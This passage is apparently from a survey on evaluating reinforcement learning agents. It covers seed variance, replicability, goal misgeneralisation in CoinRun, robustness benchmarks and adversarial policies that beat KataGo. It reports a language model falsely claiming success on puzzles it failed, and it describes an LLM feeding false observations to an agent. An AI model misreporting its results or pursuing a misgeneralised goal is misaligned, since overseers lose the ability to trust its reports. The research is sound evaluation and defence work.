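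1. Train each algorithm a few times, for example five.
2. Calculate the difference between their total scores, then shuffle the scores between the algorithms many times and recalculate it. If the algorithms are equally good, the real difference should look like the shuffled ones.
3. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, stop and declare a difference. The threshold is stricter than in a single test, because the permitted error is divided among the planned looks.
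4. Otherwise, train another batch and repeat, up to a maximum set in advance.

Shuffling does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve, but it needs a minimum amount of data. With three runs of each algorithm, the six scores can be divided into two equal groups in only ten ways, so even the most extreme result has a p-value of 10% and the test can never show a significant difference at the 5% level.

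Mathieu and colleagues compared AdaStop with ordinary tests on existing runs of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. AdaStop reached a power of 82% with about 12 runs per algorithm on average, while the ordinary tests needed 15 to reach 80%. In a larger comparison on the same task, five runs were enough to separate SAC from PPO, TRPO and DDPG. When two algorithms were too close to separate, AdaStop used all 30 permitted runs. It therefore saves the most runs when algorithms are easy to tell apart, but few in the close comparisons that worry Jordan and colleagues.

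AdaStop can also be less reliable when runs sometimes fail, because it strictly tests whether two sets of scores have the same distribution, and only approximately whether they have the same mean. Mathieu and colleagues simulated an algorithm whose runs fell into two groups, 90% in one and 10% in the other, and compared it with a steady algorithm with the same mean. In the most extreme case, AdaStop declared a difference 20% of the time instead of 5%. It also compares algorithms on one task at a time, so it can't directly rank them across all of Atari.

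#### Asking a smaller question

Patterson and colleagues bluntly advise researchers who cannot complete enough runs to do a different experiment. They argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat could not justify a one-rat study, and that the same standard applies to Atari experiments. Comparing fewer algorithms also reduces the number of runs needed. Five algorithms form ten pairs, and if ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%, rather than the 5% for a single test. Correcting for this takes more runs. Two of the guide's four authors also co-wrote the position paper by Jordan and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is not entirely independent.

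They applied their own advice to a well-known result, that SAC outperforms DDPG on HalfCheetah. They used 30 runs, where the original study had used five. SAC's scores were lower and more spread out than the published ones. They then found that several examples in the SAC code began with 10,000 random actions, which the original paper had not mentioned. Adding these brought the mean close to the published value, but the spread remained wider. They came closest to the published curves by picking the best five of their 30 runs, though this does not prove that the original team did so.

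The ranking changed only when DDPG was also tuned. Without the random phase, tuned DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better, which extra runs alone would not have shown.

#### Faster simulators

Researchers can do more runs if each one is fast. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that programs in Julia or C++ ran about 100 times as fast as similar ones in Python, which made 10,000 runs per algorithm and task practical on simple problems. Newer simulators such as XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, use JAX, a software library that can run many copies of an environment at once on a graphics processor. This allows large samples, but only on tasks simple enough to simulate this way. A precise ranking of algorithms in a grid world may not hold on other tasks.

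Training with more seeds reduces only one kind of uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid to separate three sources of variation in a score: the training seed, the test map, and chance during the test episodes. Reducing the uncertainty from these sources requires more seeds, more maps, and more test episodes, respectively.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds and 20 points between maps, and a team tests five trained agents on the same four maps. If the two variances add, and the team runs enough episodes to average out other noise, the standard error of the mean score is √(10²/5 + 20²/4), or about 11 points. Training five more agents lowers it only to 10.5, while testing the original five on four more maps lowers it to 8.4.

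## Trained agents that score alike and act differently

More runs give a better estimate of an algorithm's score, but they do not show how the agents earned it. The third premise was that the agent in use acts like the agents in the tests. Equal returns do not establish this, because a return is a sum of rewards and very different behaviour can produce the same total.

Suppose two training runs with the same setup produce warehouse carts that deliver the same number of boxes per hour. One cart avoids the packing area, where people work, and the other takes an equally long route through it. The reward counts only boxes, so training favours neither route. If engineers spend a month checking the first cart and then retrain it, their findings may not apply to the new one.

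In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) found similar differences among 780 agents trained to navigate a small wheeled robot, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. They checked the agents with formal verification, in which a program either finds an input that makes the network break a stated rule or proves that no such input exists. The rules covered three kinds of avoidable collision and three ways of turning on the spot forever. Of the 780 agents, 778 broke at least one rule. The two that passed also behaved differently from each other. One needed an obstacle to be twice as far away as the other did before it would drive forward.

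The program proved that 64 of the 260 PPO agents would never drive into an obstacle slightly to their left when they could turn away. If a team had replaced one of those 64 with another PPO agent from the pool, the replacement would have passed the same check about one time in four. Amir and colleagues saved five agents per seed at different points in training, so not all of this variation comes from the seed. An agent also fails the check if a single possible sensor reading would lead it to drive into the obstacle, however rarely the robot would encounter that reading.

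Training runs seem to differ most in the behaviour that training specifies least. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, with a reward only for correct answers. The runs solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In a control experiment, the model learned to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when to say it, and how often it did so ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Smaller experiments with other model families did not show the same large spread in admissions.

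### How repeatable one agent is

Some differences show up in the scores when researchers look at more than the average. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained PPO and two related algorithms, A2C and ACKTR, with ten seeds each on five Atari games. Each trained agent then played 100 games.

In Q*bert, the distribution of scores for individual A2C agents had two peaks. Their mean score, 2,425, fell between the peaks and was among their least common scores. In Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when the scores of all the agents were combined, which means that some agents were better than others. Picking a good agent would therefore help in Space Invaders but not in Q*bert, where the same agent has both good and bad games.

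PPO's mean score in Breakout was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation is about 101, so the mean is precise but doesn't reliably predict the score of the next game. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which requires little extra compute because playing more games with a trained agent takes far less than training another.

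They also warn against choosing the agent with the highest single score. Suppose one agent always scores 500, and another averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100. If the second agent's scores follow a bell curve, its best score over 100 games will be around 650, so it would be chosen despite its lower average.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, illustrate the problem with two breakfast robots that have the same expected return. Robot A cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while robot B always cooks a slightly less good one. They call the spread of a single policy's returns its policy reproducibility. To measure it they use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their own median. They then subtract a multiple of the MAD from the mean:

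LCB = mean return − α × MAD

LCB stands for lower confidence bound, and the user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. But the measure can fail on the example that motivates it. In this table, a superb breakfast scores 100, burnt eggs score 0, and robot B always scores 85.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| LCB, for any α | 85 | 85 |
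| Standard deviation | 36 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 15% | 0 | 85 |

More than half of robot A's breakfasts score exactly the median, so its MAD is zero. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because outliers barely affect it, but the burnt eggs are outliers here, so the MAD doesn't reflect them. The standard deviation, which they offer as an alternative, does distinguish the robots.

They also trained SAC, TD3 and two versions of evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that raise the return. One version was also rewarded for consistent returns. They used ten seeds and ran each final policy 256 times. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, with random starting positions, SAC had a mean return of 7,269 and the consistency-rewarded version 5,156. With α = 2,000, SAC scored 3,646 and the consistency-rewarded version 4,865, so which algorithm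 looks better depends on α. On HalfCheetah, plain evolution strategies had a larger MAD than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise, so the method's advantage in consistency does not hold on every task.

Returns can be steady while behaviour varies, so Flageat and colleagues also compared how long each of the robot's feet touched the ground in different episodes. They calculated the distances between all pairs of episodes and took the MAD of those distances. This measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. A robot that picked at random among ten routes, each equally different from the others, would get a perfect score of zero because about nine in ten of the distances would be equal.

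### Requiring the same policy twice

A check on one agent would carry over to the next if both were certain to have the same policy. Theorists have turned this into a formal requirement called replicability, and Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first results of this kind for reinforcement learning. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

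Here S₁ and S₂ are two independent samples of experience from the same environment, and r is the algorithm's internal random numbers, which *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains as a seed that both executions share. With ρ = 0.05, the two executions must produce exactly the same policy at least 95% of the time. They differ only in the environment's randomness, whereas the runs in the earlier experiments were identical except for their seed.

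Rounding the estimates can make them replicable. Suppose two executions estimate the same value as 0.52 and 0.53. They divide the number line into intervals 0.1 wide, using their shared random numbers to choose where the grid starts, and each rounds its estimate to the middle of the interval it falls in. They get different answers only if a grid line falls between the two estimates, which has a probability of 0.01/0.1, or 10%. With a fixed grid instead of a random one, they would often disagree when the true value was near a line.

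Rounding to wider intervals makes the two estimates more likely to agree but less accurate. Collecting more data instead brings the estimates closer together before rounding, but halving the chance that they disagree on one value takes about four times as much data.

For a whole policy, the guarantees can require an extremely large amount of data. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) extended them to problems where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. For an agent that has to explore, the number of episodes in the paper's theorem grows as 1/ε⁴⁴, where ε is the permitted shortfall in return. Halving ε multiplies that number by about 18 trillion. This is a worst-case guarantee, though, and in a small experiment with a cart balancing a pole, a fraction of an existing dataset was enough to make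 the learned weights agree.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, but the same paper tested the idea on two Atari games by rounding the networks' value estimates. Across 15 runs, the agents chose the same action more often. On Breakout, however, their returns were low, so they were agreeing on wrong actions. Adding regularisation, which discourages extreme weights, kept the higher agreement and brought returns back to about normal.

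*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement so that the returned policy only has to come from a list of limited length. Engineers could check every policy in practice only if the list were much shorter than one of the paper's bounds, which allows about 8 million policies for a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

### Requiring similar behaviour

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less than an identical policy. Two agents may have different weights, as long as they choose actions with similar probabilities in the states that such agents visit. They define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm A as

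V(A) = E over pairs (i, j) [ E over states s from μ [ D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)) ] ]

The policies πᵢ and πⱼ come from two independent runs. The distribution μ describes how often the algorithm's agents visit each state, averaged over runs. D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and a lower V means more consistent behaviour. For D, Hussing and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities p and q is

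KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

It is zero when the probabilities are the same. In their experiments they average the two directions, KL(p, q) and KL(q, p).

#### Temperature and disagreement

Their main theorem concerns agents that choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the estimated value and α is now the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice almost uniform, and a low one makes the agent pick the action with the highest estimated value nearly every time.

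Let Δ be the largest difference between the two runs' value estimates for any action in the state, and let κ be a number chosen to set how much divergence is acceptable. By the theorem, if both runs use a temperature of at least Δ/κ, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ.

Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and the other values them at 0.9 and 1.0. Then Δ is 0.1.

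| | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: probability of the first action | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| Run 2: probability of the first action | 26.9% | 0.005% |
| KL divergence | 0.46 | 10.0 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that both runs choose the same action | 39% | 0.01% |

At the lower temperature, runs whose value estimates differ by 0.1 almost always choose different actions. Each run would still estimate a value of about 1.0 for its own choice, so these estimates would not reveal the difference in behavior.

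The proof splits the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities into two parts. The first is the difference in the estimated value of the chosen action, divided by the temperature α, and it cannot exceed Δ/α. The second comes from the sums that normalize each policy's probabilities. Every term in one sum is at most exp(Δ/α) times the matching term in the other, so this part cannot exceed Δ/α either. The log ratio is therefore at most 2Δ/α, which is 2κ when α = Δ/κ. In the example, the two sums are equal, so the second part is zero, which is one reason the actual divergence is well below the bound.

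Agents with similar action probabilities can still choose different actions. Even at temperature 0.1, the two agents choose differently 61% of the time. Small divergences also add up over an episode, and 100 decisions like this one would have a combined divergence of 46.

### Estimating disagreement from a single run

The theorem assumes that each run has access to the other's value estimates, which is rarely practical. Hussing and colleagues' method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), replaces the second run with a second network. SAC and similar algorithms already train two value networks on the same data, and QED uses the difference between their estimates to set the temperature in each state.

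1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. For each action, calculate the difference between the two networks' value estimates.
3. Combine the eight differences into an upper expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to the larger ones.
4. Divide the result by the number of action dimensions and by a setting k. This gives the temperature, within fixed upper limits and with SAC's usual temperature as the minimum.

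A smaller k raises the temperature and makes runs more alike. As the two networks' outputs become more similar, the temperature falls and the agent acts less randomly.

The method depends on whether two networks in one run disagree about as much as two separate runs would. Across 18 tasks, early disagreement within runs accounted for 77% of the variation in disagreement between runs. Early disagreement therefore indicates which tasks produce more disagreement between runs, but it is weaker evidence about individual states. The two networks learn from the same experience, so they may agree about an action that a run with different experience would value differently.

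Raising the temperature alone can also ruin training. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, Hussing and colleagues gave SAC data only from around one of them. At a temperature of 0.1, SAC learned that action. At 0.15, it tried more actions outside the data, where its value estimates were far too high, and drifted away from the real rewards. They therefore tested QED on two algorithms designed to limit such errors. One was SAC with layer normalisation, and the other, MAD-SAC, also trains its value networks on data from a learned model of the environment.

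#### Results on 18 tasks

The tests used 18 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with ten seeds and 2 million steps per run. QED reduced the KL divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with a well-chosen k the returns stayed about the same. Reducing the divergence to its lowest level lowered MAD-SAC's performance by roughly 5% and SAC's by more than 10%. A fixed high temperature also made MAD-SAC's runs more alike, but at the lowest divergence the mean return was about 7% lower than with QED.

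With MAD-SAC, the confidence interval for the return became up to 50% narrower with the same number of runs, which suggests less variation between runs. SAC showed no such improvement, because some of its runs became unstable.

A hundredfold fall in KL divergence could simply mean that the agents had become more random. These agents draw their actions from bell curves, and making two equally wide curves ten times wider divides their KL divergence by 100, even if their centres stay where they are. But Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between different agents' actions over 100 steps, and it fell considerably too. In one running task, three ordinary agents started with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while three QED agents all started with a wide jump.

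The main drawback is slower learning. The agent has to keep exploring until its two value networks agree, which can take a long time, and Hussing and colleagues attribute part of the lost performance to this delay. The trade-off is worse on tasks with more action dimensions, where the divergence often stays above 1, a threshold they consider important for similar behaviour over many steps.

### Consistent agents that are useless or unsafe

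A policy that takes the same action in every state has a perfect V of zero if every run produces it, and so does a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. Hussing and colleagues therefore insist on measuring consistency together with a second criterion, such as return. The warehouse cart that never moves would fail on return, but agents with a high return can still be consistent in dangerous ways.

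V also covers only the states that the agents visit. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to copy an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They proved that 82 of the networks behaved identically on this task, so V would be exactly zero for them. When they gave five of these 82 networks seven jobs, the chances of completing them all were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. These networks learned by imitation rather than from reward, but the limit applies to any measure computed only on familiar states.

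Agents trained with different seeds can also all have dangerous faults, though not necessarily the same ones. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 PPO agents, differing only in seed, to steer around obstacles. None of the five best collided in 100 trials, yet formal verification found inputs that would make each of them collide. Retraining with another seed would probably not have removed the problem, since none of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe on every input.

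Making runs more alike does not by itself remove such faults. Feng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour when it gave a wrong answer, and how often the model admitted failure then varied less between runs. Across 19 pairs of runs with a larger model, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.28 to 0.09. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures.

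A fault is harder to detect by comparing agents if they all share it. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a way to choose among high-scoring agents that differ only in seed, based on how much they disagree about inputs outside their training conditions. If all the agents make the same mistake or have learned the same unintended goal, they won't disagree.

Differences between agents can be useful. When Gross and colleagues let their five taxi networks vote on each action, the group completed seven jobs every time, while the networks on their own did so 42% of the time on average. With eight jobs, the vote always failed. Five identical agents would gain nothing from voting. A company that runs a thousand carts with the same policy can find a fault by testing one cart and fix it in all of them, but any fault it misses is in every cart.

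## Whether scores hold under new conditions and hostile opponents

The fourth premise was that the tests cover the conditions of use. An agent can meet this premise in one respect but not another, so it helps to distinguish three properties.

- Generalisation is how well an agent performs on new instances of the kind it trained on. For a warehouse cart, that could be a new floor plan from the same computer program that drew the training plans.
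- Robustness to shifted conditions is how well performance holds when something changes that training never varied, such as the grip of the floor.
- Robustness to an opponent is how well performance holds when someone chooses the conditions to make the agent fail.

Suppose the cart can handle every floor plan except those with a ring-shaped aisle, where it circles forever. The program draws such a plan once in every 1,000, so the cart succeeds on 99.9% of new plans. In a building where one hall in ten has a ring-shaped aisle, the same cart succeeds 90% of the time. A rival who can move the shelves will build a ring every time, so the cart will always fail.

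Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the goal of robust training as

max over π of [ min over U in F of J(π, U) ]

J is the expected return, as before, and U is whatever is uncertain, which may be the agent's observations, its actions, the rewards, or the rules by which the environment responds. F is the set of values that U may take. The formula selects the policy whose worst-case return over F is highest. If F includes the ring-shaped aisle, the cart's worst case is complete failure, whatever its average, but the same cart looks excellent if F excludes that aisle. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a stated F.

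### Atari games that repeat exactly

In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, each game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. An agent can therefore earn a high score by memorising a sequence of joystick moves and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm built to do this, called the Brute. It records the sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier study that used a different way of scoring, the Brute beat the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games.

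Starting each episode with a random number of idle steps, a common Atari setting, does not stop the Brute, because the game is still deterministic after that point. Machado and colleagues therefore proposed sticky actions, where the environment has a 25% chance at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of executing the agent's new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, it takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time, and later than that 6% of the time. These short delays ruin a memorised sequence, because the chance that 100 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion.

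The table gives mean scores after 50 million frames of training, with exact repetition and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, exact | Brute, sticky | DQN, exact | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

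When the games repeated exactly, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 60% of its score on every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. A simpler learning algorithm with hand-designed image features fell in between, losing nearly a fifth of its score on two of the games.

This is good evidence that DQN can learn without exact repetition. It is weaker evidence about how robust a trained agent is, because the DQN agents in the sticky columns also trained with sticky actions. The experiment does not show how a network trained without random delays would perform if they were added afterwards.

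### Levels the agent has not seen

Sticky actions change the timing of an agent's moves, but the agent still plays the same game from the same start. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, call such remedies superficial, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations. They prefer games in which a program can generate an almost endless supply of levels, so that researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others.

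The first of these games was CoinRun. A character starts at the left of the level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five seeds.

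| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of those levels but failed on one in three new levels. Ranking agents by their scores on training levels can even reverse their order on new levels. Among the small networks, the one trained on 100 levels scored highest on its training levels but lowest on new ones.

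The number of training levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones varies a good deal with the network and the game. In CoinRun, the larger network had almost closed the gap at 4,000 levels. In a game of randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

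Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its performance on new CoinRun levels more than any of the standard remedies from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights or altering the images. Random actions can therefore be useful in training, even though a test that adds them to familiar levels does not measure generalisation.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also imitated the usual Atari set-up by giving agents the levels in a fixed order and making them complete each one before moving to the next. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

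A good result on Procgen still covers only the kinds of level its generators produce. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found that for some games, agents trained on generated levels could play new levels from the same generator. The agents' success on levels designed by people depended heavily on how the generator worked.

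### The coin that moved

CoinRun generates levels with varied obstacles but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on these levels and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor learning one over the other.

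Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them for something other than the reward it trained on. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because its skills can take it to states that the incompetent agent would never reach.

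Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent earns a low reward in the new environment, and its path τ through that environment satisfies, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would produce the path, averaged over many possible reward functions. The right side is the probability that a policy with no particular goal would produce it. Both were calculated only for a small gridworld, since the calculation is impractical for large networks. "Go right" is therefore a hypothesis that fits the CoinRun agents' behaviour. Further experiments supported it over the rival hypothesis that the agents were heading for the wall behind the coin.

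A success rate can make this kind of failure look like a partial loss of skill. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies along the route. The paper suggests that the trained agent scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

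Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games.

- Mice that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent that earned rewards only for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

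The behaviour was consistent across training seeds, so extra runs would not have exposed it, and neither would extra levels from the original generator.

Varying the coin's position during training largely solved the problem, and placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels made a great difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication of the original result. It also reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. In the maze, however, agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it had varied over quite a large area. In both games the researchers already knew that the object's usual location was misleading the agents, whereas the designer of a real task would first have to notice such a coincidence.

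### Benchmarks that add disturbances

Some benchmarks are designed to disturb the agent. The most systematic of those discussed here is *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which has more than sixty tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, and can introduce disturbances at any of three stages.

| What changes | Real-world counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes, including its reward | Faulty sensors | Random noise added to each reading |
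| What the agent does | Faulty motors | Random noise added to each force |
| How the environment responds | Wear, weather, a different building | Longer legs, stronger wind, a table further away |

A disturbance can be drawn at random, set as a fixed shift, or chosen by an adversary. It can be present throughout training or appear only in the tests. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, from 2024, that covers only changes in the environment.

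One experiment used PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when the noise was present only in testing. The sticky-action experiment did not compare disturbances present during training with those introduced only in testing. The HalfCheetah results suggest that how well agents cope with a disturbance they trained with is a poor guide to how well they cope with one they first meet after training.

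Algorithms designed for robustness also had trouble. OMPO, which is meant for changing environments, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied. Of three others tested on robot-arm tasks, one kept learning steadily and two were less robust. Gu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to researchers usually designing a method for one type of disturbance and testing it in their own environment.

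In one experiment, noise chosen to do harm reduced PPO's performance more than uniform random noise in the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. A large language model received the task, the current state and the reward, then supplied PPO with false observations. It was only one attacker and was not trained for the purpose, so PPO's worst-case performance within that range may be lower still.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

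Go seems a good place to look for robustness against an opponent, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and are trained throughout to avoid losing. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches per move.

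In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies, which are agents whose only goal is to beat one particular opponent.

1. They froze KataGo, so that it could no longer learn.
2. They gave the attacker a network with random weights and let it play against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because it was supposed to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
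3. When the attacker looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies. It had no access to the weights.
4. They started with an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to stronger versions, and later to more search, as the attacker began to win.

The resulting attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training computation. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

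The researchers then trained a new attacker against this protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works without the protective rule, as the table shows.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
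|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps KataGo against the attacker, but with 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most users. The attacker's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%. Even 58% would be remarkable for an attacker that loses to human amateurs.

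### Defences against the ring attack

In December 2022, KataGo began training on positions from the ring attack in 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

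Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved defender. The third replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer. Convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why they misjudge large rings.

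| Defence | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as % of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6 |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13 |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9 |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9 |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26 |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26 |
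| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467 |

The last percentage is high because the transformer had little training and because the figure includes the compute used to train the original attacker, from which the new one started. The additional training alone used less compute than the defender's training.

In the attack behind the 91% in the top row, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented it from taking stones back. All the other attackers in the table used variants of the ring instead. After the arms race, the defender could beat every earlier attacker, but it lost to rings that differed slightly in size, position or contents. Tseng and colleagues note that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well.

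The arms race also left the defender somewhat weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never played against it before. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against copies of itself.

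In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They took 24 recorded games in which a ring was already forming and had the original attacker play on from each position 30 times. The attacker succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo had looked safer than this before Wang and colleagues retrained their attacker.

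No defence in these studies has withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it, though several have made attacks require more resources. Tseng and colleagues propose finding ways to generate many different attacks with fewer resources, so that the defender can train on them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a game-playing agent does badly, without needing a trained attacker. Attackers could also use such a method.

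### From superhuman to dependable

Before these experiments, one could have argued for KataGo's dependability as follows.

1. KataGo beats the best human players in ordinary games.
2. It became this strong by playing against an opponent that was always trying to beat it.
3. A player with that strength and that training has no weakness that a much weaker player could exploit.
4. KataGo will therefore reliably beat any weaker player.

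The experiments show that a player can be superhuman in ordinary games, as KataGo is, and still have a weakness that a weaker player can exploit. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, KataGo trained only against itself, and an opponent that misjudges rings of stones in the same way will not punish the mistake.

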